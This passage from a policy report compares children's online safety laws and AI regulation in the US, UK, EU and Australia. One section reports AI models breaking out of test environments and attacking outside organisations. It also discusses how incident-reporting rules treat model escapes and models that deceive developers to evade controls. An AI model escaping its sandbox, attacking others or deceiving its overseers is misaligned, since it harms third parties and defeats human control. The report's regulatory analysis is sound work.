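Other states had begun to change the wording before the 2026 ruling. Maryland's 2024 code kept the phrase "best interests of children" but defined it with a list of harms, including physical or financial harm that is material and reasonably foreseeable, and severe psychological harm. It also kept impact assessments, so it carries both risks that caused problems in California.

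EPIC says that the Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina codes do not use the terms the judges found vague, so NetChoice will find it hard to use the ruling against them. Vermont's 2025 code, for example, requires companies to avoid causing reasonably foreseeable emotional distress, compulsive use or discrimination through their design or use of data. It defines compulsive use as repeated use that materially disrupts activities such as sleeping, eating or learning. A company therefore knows that lost sleep can count and roughly how serious it must be, which California's Act left open. "Emotional distress" is less clear, and a judge could ask whether hurt feelings count and how serious they must be.

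NetChoice sued over Maryland's code in February 2025 and over South Carolina's in February 2026. The Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind courts in either state, or in Vermont or Nebraska. Judges there could be more tolerant of broad wording, or reject the narrower versions too.

States have recently done better with laws that set a fixed age for using social media. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law Restricting Under-16-Year-Old Social Media* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a different appeals court rejected NetChoice's challenge to a Georgia law restricting access for under-16s. Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban* reports a similar result for Florida's restrictions. A fixed age removes most of the doubt about whom a law covers, but these laws restrict access to speech, something California's design code mostly avoided.

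### Why the same words work in the UK

"Best interests" is no more precise in the Children's Code than in California's Act. But the ICO has published pages of guidance on it, answers companies' questions, and usually tells them what is wrong before it considers a penalty, as it did with Snap. A company in California might get its first authoritative answer in a lawsuit. The Act's preamble referred to the UK's guidance, and the Act set up an expert working group, but the group could only make recommendations to the legislature.

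This supports Black's view that certainty depends on a shared understanding of what the words mean. Family courts share an understanding of "best interests", and the ICO and the companies it supervises have been building one since 2020. California tried to adopt the phrase without the institution that interprets it. The state could fix this by giving a regulator the power to define the terms in binding rules before anyone has to pay a penalty.

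The two legal systems also give companies different ways to challenge these duties. A British court cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, whether for vagueness or for restricting speech. Companies can dispute how the ICO applies the law, as TikTok has done, but a successful challenge usually decides only their own case.

The phrase has also been tested less severely in the UK, because no ICO fine has rested on it alone. If Parliament made the code binding, as the 5Rights Foundation wants, companies would have more reason to dispute what its vaguest standards mean. Parliament would not risk losing the law as California did, but it could expect longer appeals.

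American courts enforce some very broad duties. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligence in the design of addictive features, according to Johnson. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, which is hardly more precise than "best interests". But a jury applies it after the harm, to evidence about particular people, much as a family court does. The Ninth Circuit's ruling is therefore a problem mainly for broad duties that companies must apply in advance, under threat of penalties, without guidance on what the words mean.

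### What this means for American AI laws

Laws that require AI developers to report risks are more likely to survive in court if the required reports are factual. A state could probably require a company to report security breaches, or the results of specified tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks. A duty to report whether a chatbot's answers might harm a child's well-being would be much more like the reporting duties that failed in court, because the company would have to say which answers are harmful.

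Many requirements fall between these two. California's AI statutes, for example, require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. A developer could argue that such a plan contains opinions on a controversial subject. The state could reply that the risk comes from what a model enables people to do, and that writing the plan does not require anyone to judge lawful speech. The 2024 ruling helps the state somewhat, because the judges said that reporting certain types of risk "might not create a problem", but that was a passing remark and does not bind other courts.

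*NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced a case in November against a law that makes websites display warnings written by the state. Courts are more lenient about purely factual, uncontroversial notices, so a notice that a user is talking to a machine should be easier to defend than a state-written warning that chatbots damage mental health.

Broad duties of care are harder to draft. A ban on AI systems that are "materially detrimental" to users' well-being would repeat California's wording and probably meet the same result in court. Legislators can instead name the harms, say how serious they must be, and set a test based on a product's effect on users generally, not on any one user. A list of named harms will miss some that nobody has thought of, so this approach would lose some of the flexibility that let British law cover My AI without amendment. Giving a regulator power to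 add to the list could restore part of that flexibility.

General-purpose AI has so many uses that an entire AI law would be harder to block on free-speech grounds. Companies use the same models to write software, answer medical questions and summarise contracts, and a trade association challenging the whole law would have to show how it affected all of these uses. NetChoice failed to do this for a definition that covered taxi apps and payment services. However, legislators lose this advantage if the law imposes the same duty on every company and that duty restricts speech each time. California's requirement to write impact assessments did this, and the judges blocked it without needing to survey the companies it covered.

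## Do fixed age limits work better than flexible duties?

American courts have recently been more willing to accept a fixed minimum age for using social media than a broad duty to design it well. In December 2025, Australia became the first country to stop under-16s from holding accounts on the main platforms, and the UK government plans to follow in May 2027. An age limit looks like the clearest rule available, since it depends only on whether a child is under 16 and has an account. If precise rules work better than principles, age limits should work better than flexible duties.

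### What the Australian law requires

The Australian law covers services that have social interaction as a significant purpose and let users connect with each other and post material. Since March 2026 a service must also have a recommender system or a "logged in feature", as defined in the rules. The law doesn't cover online games or standalone messaging apps. *Social media age restrictions*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the services the regulator believes are covered, including Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Reddit, Twitch and Kick. Children who get round the limit face no penalty, and neither do their parents.

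Companies have to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts, so the law combines a fixed age rule with a duty framed as a principle. In its March progress report, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), eSafety stressed that this is not "a prescriptive test" and that courts ultimately decide what is reasonable. Its guidance does rule out relying on self-declaration alone, which many services used at sign-up before the ban, according to Medianet (2025).

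### Accounts removed and children who remain

By mid-December 2025 the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, and by early March they had blocked another 310,000. No British regulator has produced a change on that scale so quickly. But many children had several accounts, and some accounts were dormant.

Researchers at eSafety, with advice from Stanford University's Social Media Lab, questioned the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026. They published the results in eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026):

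| Measure | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on at least one of the ten platforms | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used at least one of them in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Had a Snapchat account | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| Had a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Had an Instagram account | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| Had used Pinterest, which eSafety did not list | 16.6% | 21.8% |

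The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell much less. Children can watch many videos without logging in, or borrow a parent's account. YouTube lost the most accounts, but the researchers found no statistically significant fall in the number of children using it. The law covers only accounts, so a platform can show videos to a 12-year-old who isn't logged in without breaching it. The platform also knows less about that child, so it will probably find it harder to apply protections meant for children.

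The survey has no comparison group, so other causes could explain some of the change. It may also understate the effect, because Meta removed over 500,000 accounts in the weeks before the law took effect (Meta, 2026), and some of the children had probably lost their accounts before they first answered the survey. The regulator is evaluating a law that it also enforces, although outside academics reviewed the report.

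Other surveys also suggest that most children stayed on social media. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports a survey by the research company Pureprofile in which 78% of under-16s were still using social media platforms. *New study finds 85% of kids are still using social media* (Cornell, 2026) gives a higher figure six months after the ban began. An earlier eSafety survey of parents was more encouraging, with the share who said their child had an account falling from 49.7% to 31.3%. But that survey included 8- and 9-year-olds, and parents may know less than they think. In the later survey, the share of parents who were unaware that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. The increase was confined to parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds.

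These figures may already be out of date. Meta had removed just over 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by the end of June 2026. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) puts the total for the first year at 1,536,000, so about half of these were removed in the last five months. Meta attributes the increase to better detection and stronger blocks on repeat sign-ups, but it also came after eSafety began investigating the company. Some of the accounts may belong to the same children signing up again.

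### Why so many accounts survived

Most children who kept their accounts did not need elaborate workarounds. About half (50.2%) said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another 18.2% said it had guessed their age wrongly, and 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over. Fewer had used a VPN, software that makes a user appear to be in another country, or had help from a parent. Evasion could become more common if platforms start asking everyone to confirm their age, since children have had little reason to try it so far.

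The March report describes how some platforms made the limit easy to avoid:

- At least one invited children who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check in case they had entered the wrong age.
- Some let users repeat a face scan ten times or more, although the companies that supply the technology generally advise no more than five attempts.
- Some blocked a child who entered an age under 16 for only a few hours, after which the child could try an older one.
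- Some asked a parent who reported a child's account for proof of parenthood, such as a lawyer's letter.

Repeated attempts matter because software that estimates age from a face is least accurate near the age limit. Suppose it wrongly passes a 15-year-old one time in five. If attempts were independent, 67% of 15-year-olds would get through within five attempts and 89% within ten. The real figures would be lower because scans of the same face are not independent, but a cap of five attempts would still let many through. This is why eSafety wants platforms to move a suspected child on to a stronger method, such as a check against a bank record.

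A service can have an age check and still use any of these practices. As with Instagram's search filters, a regulator learns little from knowing that a feature exists and has to test whether it works.

### A year without a penalty

By March 2026 eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and it aimed to decide on some enforcement action by the middle of the year. In October Anika Wells, the communications minister, said the regulator was preparing to take the five services to court, but *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that it had not yet filed a case. The investigation was still going on in December (Smalley, 2026, *Under pressure from Australia, Meta says it has removed 1.5 million*).

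The delay comes largely from the word "reasonable". eSafety (2026) explained in July that it has to show which steps each company could have taken, how well they work, what they cost and which ones the company took. Evidence that thousands of 14-year-olds have accounts does not establish any of this. The ICO took much longer to open its cases against Reddit and Imgur, but they were easier to prove because neither company had done anything to enforce its own minimum age.

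In June the Australian government announced that it would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million and let eSafety demand evidence from other companies, such as app stores and suppliers of age checks (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). A Senate committee backed the bill in August (So, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*, 2026), and by October Wells was describing the new powers as in use. The powers will probably help more than the larger fine, because a fine is no threat to a company until the regulator can prove a breach.

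The scope of the law has also been unsettled. The regulator can't formally declare that a service is covered, so each company assesses itself and a court decides any dispute. The minister rewrote the definition of a covered platform less than four months after the law took effect. *Social media minimum age restrictions* (Gascoyne, Sivell and Grassi, 2026), from the law firm Clayton Utz, discusses whether gaming platforms could be covered next. Kaplow's theory predicts this problem, since rules for a changing market need frequent rewriting. The age limit also faces legal challenges, which courts had scheduled for November, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026).

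### How the Children's Code hardened

The UK began with a flexible standard on age. Under Standard 3 of the Children's Code, a company should either be as sure of its users' ages as the risks require or protect everyone as if they were children. The ICO has gradually narrowed this choice without changing the standard's wording.

In October 2021, a month after the code took full effect, the Information Commissioner said in an opinion on age assurance that companies whose use of data carries high risks should establish users' ages with the highest possible certainty or apply the code to all users. In September 2022 the ICO made clear that the code also covers adults-only services if children are likely to use them, so a pornography site could no longer avoid the code just by stating that it was for adults.

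Supervision had little effect on age checks at first. The ICO took a harder line after fining Reddit and MediaLab in February 2026. In its open letter of 12 March, it told platforms with a minimum age that they must stop relying on children to state their own ages. It also wrote directly to TikTok, Snapchat, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X to ask for evidence that their checks were good enough. On the same day, Ofcom called on platforms to enforce their minimum ages.

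A standard that let each company choose its method had become close to a ban on one method. Black expects principles to develop this way, as guidance slowly turns them into rules. The change took about four and a half years, during which under-13s could join many platforms by typing a false date of birth. The ICO had a stronger case for demanding age checks than it would have had in 2020, because it could point to technology that platforms could readily use. But by 2026 Reddit had spent nearly four years under the code without asking new users their age, so the wait was probably much longer than the technology required.

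### What Ofcom found about age checks

The Online Safety Act gave Ofcom a more precise standard to enforce. Since July 2025, services that allow pornography have had to use "highly effective" checks that users are over 18, and Ofcom's guidance lists methods that can qualify. The ten most popular pornography sites had all adopted such checks, according to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*, and Ofcom fined one provider, AVS, £1 million. In January 2026, a minister told Parliament that over 6,000 services were using highly effective checks (Parallel Parliament, *Social Media*, 2026).

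Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026), which mainly covers the first six months of the new duties, concluded that age checks work when companies implement them properly, but that no method rules out circumvention. Some pornography sites were gaining users because they had no checks, so incomplete enforcement rewards sites that break the law. RPC's *Online Safety* (2026) reports that VPN use also rose in the six months after the checks began. Adults who dislike showing identification use VPNs too, so the rise doesn't measure how many children were evading the checks.

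Adult sites adopted age checks faster than Australian platforms enforced the minimum age of 16. The clearer standard for adult sites may be one reason. Another is that pornography sites seek adult customers and lose only underage visitors to the checks, while teenagers are a large part of the audience for Snapchat and TikTok.

Ofcom rejected age inference, in which a platform estimates age from a user's behaviour, as a way to enforce a minimum age. A platform can infer a child's age only after the child has joined and used the service for some time. The method can still help find children who got past the first check. Meta relies partly on age inference in Australia, where it scans posts for clues such as birthday parties and school years.

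MLex reported that 52% of the children in the ICO's August 2026 survey said they would try to bypass age checks. The survey measured their intentions, not whether they would succeed, and the figure doesn't show which kind of check they had in mind. Entering a false date of birth takes seconds, but fooling a check that compares a passport photograph with a live face is much harder. The figure is a good reason to stop using self-declaration, but a weaker reason to give up on age limits.

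### The UK's decision to raise the age to 16

The British government announced its plan for an age limit in June 2026, after a public consultation. Its *Fact sheet* (2026) gives the support of nine in ten parents as a main reason, and reports that two thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should be kept off at least some platforms. People who answer consultations tend to have strong views, so these figures probably overstate public support. A later consultation drew more than 116,000 responses, including 14,000 from children and young people. Among the children, 34% opposed age restrictions and 47% wanted access to at least some platforms, according to EconoTimes' *UK Lays Rules That Would Raise Social Media Account Age to 16* (2026).

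The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 8 December. If both Houses approve them, the limit will take effect on 26 May 2027. The fact sheet described the plan as following the Australian model, but the final version is more precise in several places:

| | Australia | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Which services | Those with social interaction as a significant purpose, plus a recommender or "logged in feature" | Those that show users' content and have either an infinite feed, or persuasive features alongside prominent interaction between users |
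| Who identifies them | Each company assesses itself, and courts settle disputes | Ofcom publishes a list of large services, due by 7 May 2027 |
| What companies must do | Take reasonable steps | Use highly effective age checks |
| Use without an account | Outside the limit | Further regulations planned, to stop platforms offering features such as infinite feeds this way |
| Maximum fine | A$49.5 million at first, with a doubling announced in June 2026 | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

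The UK government's *Childhood first* (2026) names the ten platforms covered by Australia's ban, except Kick, and adds Discord and Pinterest, which Australian children used more after the ban. Irish Legal News' *UK government announces social media ban for under 16s* reports that the UK ban could cover up to 200 platforms. Messaging, email, online games, education, health, music streaming and shopping services are exempt. By May 2027 the government also intends to restrict livestreaming and contact with strangers for under-16s on all services, including games. For 16- and 17-year-olds, it intends to set a night-time curfew and turn off autoplay by default, though they could change these settings.

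In June, Ofcom told the government that "clarity in the law" had made the Online Safety Act easier to comply with and enforce in its first year, and asked for regulations that were as specific as possible about the services covered (Griffiths, 2026, *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott*). A regulator has its own reasons to prefer duties whose breach is easy to prove, but the Australian experience supports the request.

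The decision suggests that ministers have limited confidence in design duties. They would have much less reason to keep 15-year-olds off Instagram if they thought that the Children's Code and the Online Safety Act had made it suitable for them. Yet the new limit also depends on design, because a platform could avoid it by replacing its infinite feed with a basic, view-only service. The Children's Code lists continuous scrolling among the strategies that companies use to keep people online, but it does not ban the feature outright. A company that wants to keep its young users now knows exactly which features to remove, but it could also use that precision to evade the limit, perhaps by adding a button that children have to press every hundred posts.

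### The case for an age limit

A better argument for fixed age limits than the number of accounts removed is that a limit for everyone reduces the pressure to join social media. Parents who keep only their own 13-year-old off it may leave that child isolated. A design duty can make a platform safer but can't reduce the pressure to join. The Australian government compares its social media ban with minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Many teenagers drink despite those limits, but few people would abolish them for that reason.

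The Australian evidence gives this argument some early support. Between the two surveys, the share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. The share who thought that children without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. A national advertising campaign and heavy news coverage could explain part of these changes. The changes are also much smaller than supporters hoped for, and most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing or offline activities. The researchers did not expect such changes within three months, so these results aren't evidence that the law has failed. About two thirds of Australian parents supported the limit both before and after it began.

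### The case against relying on one

The Liberal Democrats criticise the British version because some platforms could recategorise themselves, and children could move to smaller and possibly more harmful ones. Self (2026), in *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*, quotes their spokesperson Anna Sabine, who called it "riddled with loopholes". The Conservatives welcomed the limit but said the government must also tackle addictive design. In Australia, besides the increase at Pinterest, use of BeReal rose from 0.2% to 2.2% of children, and children reported using messaging apps and games more often. These shifts are modest, and nothing shows that the new services are worse. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, notes that the survey found no significant change in AI chatbot use.

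Children who stay on the platforms face a more serious problem. A 14-year-old who claims to be 16 loses any protections that the platform reserves for younger teenagers, and has a reason to hide the account from a parent. The rise in parents who are unaware of their children's accounts is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Platforms may also be under less pressure to design for under-16s once those children are officially absent. Some of Australia's industry codes contain measures for services that allow under-16s to hold accounts, and a service that bans them officially has no such accounts to protect. The 5Rights Foundation therefore wants strong design rules whatever happens to the age limit. *UK’s Protection of Children Code*, published by the foundation, cites research by the charity Internet Matters in which 68% of children had noticed more safety measures on their platforms,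 but 52% had experienced at least one type of online harm in the past year. In the same research, around a third of 9- to 12-year-olds used TikTok despite its minimum age of 13.

Adults also lose some privacy under age limits, since a platform can't identify 15-year-olds without learning something about everybody else. The British government says many adults will avoid a new check because their account is more than 16 years old or has a credit card attached. Smalley (2026) reports in *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media* that, on the day the government published its regulations, the ICO released reviews of 14 age-check providers and said that checks need not threaten privacy. Protecting privacy depends on each company choosing a careful provider and deleting data it doesn't need.

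Meta wants app stores or operating systems to check ages once and pass the result to every platform. This would reduce the number of companies handling identity documents. It would also move the cost and the blame from Meta to Apple and Google. Ofcom is considering what app stores should do. The Australian regulator noted that some platforms had not adopted the age signal Apple already offers, even though platforms had spent years asking app stores to do more.

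The effects of losing access are harder to measure. Most Australian children (65.4%) said the limit had not affected them, which is unsurprising because so many kept their accounts. A small proportion found it harder to communicate or felt less connected, while others reported better relationships and less pressure to be online. Both the harms and the benefits should grow if platforms start enforcing the limit properly.

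On the Australian evidence, a fixed age limit has produced faster and more measurable changes than the Children's Code did, but it has not yet kept most children off the platforms or made them safer there. The British version will be a better test of a fixed limit because it specifies the age checks and requires Ofcom to list large services. If account ownership among British under-16s also falls by only a fifth, the vague wording of the Australian duty will be a much less convincing explanation for the limited effect in Australia.

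## How do AI laws now combine rules and principles?

Australia's age limit combines a fixed number with a duty to take "reasonable steps", and the EU's AI Act of 2024 has much the same structure for general-purpose AI. A numerical threshold determines which models fall under the strictest duties, and those duties are broad. California and New York also use a threshold, but their lawmakers dropped the broad duties and required developers to publish their own safety plans. The UK has broad principles for AI with no statute behind them.

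### Which models the EU's strictest duties cover

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from the products that companies build with them. Every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. This is roughly a risk that comes with the most capable models and could seriously affect public health, safety, security or fundamental rights across the EU.

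Companies could argue about that definition for years, so lawmakers added a numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will.

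The threshold can be overridden in either direction. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that a provider whose model is above the threshold can try to show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This resembles the default settings in the Children's Code, where a company can depart from the rule for a compelling reason, except that the Commission can depart from the threshold too.

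Article 51 also addresses the problem of rules becoming outdated by requiring the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms and hardware make it necessary. The Commission can do this without reopening the whole law, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. In Kaplow's terms, this reduces the resources needed to rewrite the rule.

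The threshold is harder to check than a default setting, though, because outsiders can only estimate how much computing power a company used to train a model.

### From "assess and mitigate" to a Code of Practice

The duties on these models are much vaguer than the threshold. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires providers to evaluate their models, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents "without undue delay" and have "an adequate level" of cybersecurity. It doesn't specify how much risk may remain after mitigation.

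The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission, with contributions from companies, academics and campaigners. Its chapter on safety and security contains ten commitments. Signatories must examine four risks in particular: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also write a framework for managing these risks, give the Commission a report on each model by the time they release it, and in most cases bring in outside evaluators.

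A company that signs the Code still defines its own risk levels and decides, at least at first, which are acceptable. The Code therefore sets something like rules for much of the procedure, but a principle still governs that central judgement.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under Article 55, signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until Europe has an official technical standard. Companies that follow that standard will be legally presumed to comply. A provider that follows neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which is close to what "should" means in an ICO audit.

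The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand evaluations, restrict a model's availability and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face New EU AI Crackdown as Regulators Gain Enforcement Power* (2026). A company with annual worldwide revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

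The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing to supply information, and a challenge in the EU courts does not automatically suspend the fine. In the UK, by contrast, TikTok's appeal held up the ICO's demand for information about its recommender system.

### Does the AI Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

By 26 August 2026, 24 days after gaining its powers, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

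Several hacking incidents had given the European Commission a reason to hurry. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

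Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) describes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The case may depend on whether the Act applies at all. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt as soon as the requests to the two companies became public. The Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exemption in similarly broad terms. On this reading, the Act does not cover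 a model that hacks another company during a pre-release test, however dangerous the model is.

There are several arguments on the other side, and they are not equally good:

- **The wording of the duty.** Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. This would be odd if development were wholly exempt. But the word could refer only to models that later reach the market.
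- **Internal use.** The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the duties can reach models used for internal processes that are essential to a product or that affect people's rights. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope.
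- **Real-world testing.** The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval. A model that gets out by accident fits it badly.

The argument from internal use seems the Commission's strongest, but it would help little if the company had only tested the model and not yet used it for its staff or customers. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, though that would require a broad reading of the duty.

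The exemption can also have odd results. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish models alongside their papers may have to meet the same obligations as large companies. The Act could then cover a university researcher who shares a modest model but not a leading developer's most powerful unreleased model. Ofcom met a similar obstacle with Grok.

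Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, also criticised the choice of cases. She told Euronews that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should also cover fundamental rights and risks to society (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). The duty to assess systemic risk is broad enough to cover both. But a break-in leaves evidence investigators can use, while gradual effects on society mostly don't, so the Commission may drift towards easier cases, much as the ICO did.

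### How California and New York dropped the broad duty

California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have given developers of the largest models a broad duty to take reasonable care to avoid causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts. The law that followed in 2025, SB 53, relies mainly on transparency. According to a California State Assembly analysis of a draft, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety plans.

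New York went through the same change more quickly. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators rewrite it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's AI law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Her objection resembles the Ninth Circuit's objection to California's children's code, but she raised it before anyone had sued.

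The two statutes share their main thresholds. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's AI legislation database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and New York's, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's figure, and the total includes computing for later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on developers of these models with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

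These large developers have to produce several documents:

- a published framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which they must review every year
- a public explanation of any material change to the framework, within 30 days
- a transparency report on each new model by the time of its release, with summaries of their risk assessments
- a confidential summary for the state of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months

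"Catastrophic risk" has an unusually exact definition. The model must materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading control. A judge could not easily call this definition vague, as the Ninth Circuit did with harm to "a child". But it leaves out many harms, including most ways a chatbot might harm a teenager.

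### When a company's own plan becomes the rule

Under both statutes, a large developer that breaks its own published framework breaks the law. Standard 6 of the Children's Code likewise holds services to their own published rules, but a rule such as a minimum age of 13 is simple to test. A frontier framework is much longer, and the developer can word its promises so that they are hard to break. It is easier to check a promise to run a named test before every release than a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards".

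California's legislators gave developers more of this freedom as the bill progressed. CalMatters' record of the bill's versions, *SB 53* (2025), shows that an earlier draft required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The enacted law requires them to describe only how they "approach" ten subjects, such as thresholds, mitigations and the use of outside evaluators. The New York version is slightly firmer, requiring them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" the same subjects. The earlier Californian draft would also have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Developers can change a framework at any time if they publish and justify the new version.

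California can recover up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, and for one with $20 billion it is 0.005%. Several violations could add up, but the limits are still far below the EU's. Developers that pass the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold must also report incidents, but both states' penalty clauses cover only large developers, so a smaller company that doesn't report an incident faces no fine under those clauses.

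The states differ most in who interprets the law. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and the attorney general has to persuade a court that a developer broke the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year, but the legislature has to adopt them. New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write binding rules and ask for further reports. Large developers pay for the office, must file a disclosure statement with it every two years, and face a penalty of $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. The office could give developers authoritative answers about the law, which companies covered by California's children's code never had.

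### When developers must report an incident

The laws also set very different deadlines for telling the authorities that something has gone wrong:

| Text | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | Learning that the model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
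| California's SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Deciding that an incident has happened, or having facts that reasonably suggest it | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks |

In the EU rows, guidance turned a principle into a rule within about a year of the Act's passage. The American deadlines are exact from the start, but they apply only to events that meet the definition of a "critical safety incident".

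A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might well not meet the American definition of an incident. Three of the four kinds of incident it covers involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which presumably has to approach the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour. A model that breaks out of a test by exploiting a software flaw, without deceiving anyone, would probably fall outside all four. The developer would then have no deadline in either state, although it might have broken its own framework.

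The EU text has gaps as well. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but future ones may not be. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that stops an escaped model early may therefore have nothing to report, even if a regulator would most want to know about the escape itself.

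### Could Washington override the states?

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

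Canceling a state statute takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so an executive order can't do it. But the order gave states a reason to expect lawsuits, and the administration has also pressed Congress for a single federal law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's 72-hour deadline as one more state standard in tension with that aim.

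Legislators in both states prepared for federal intervention. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and both states can accept federal incident reports in place of their own if the federal requirements are at least as strict. The order also told officials not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, so state laws on children's chatbots look less likely to be overridden than those on frontier models.

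### Rules for companion chatbots

The chatbot statutes are much closer to the children's codes. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that California enacted more than a dozen AI laws that year. One of them, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that hold human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user. It excludes customer service bots and video game characters that talk only about the game.

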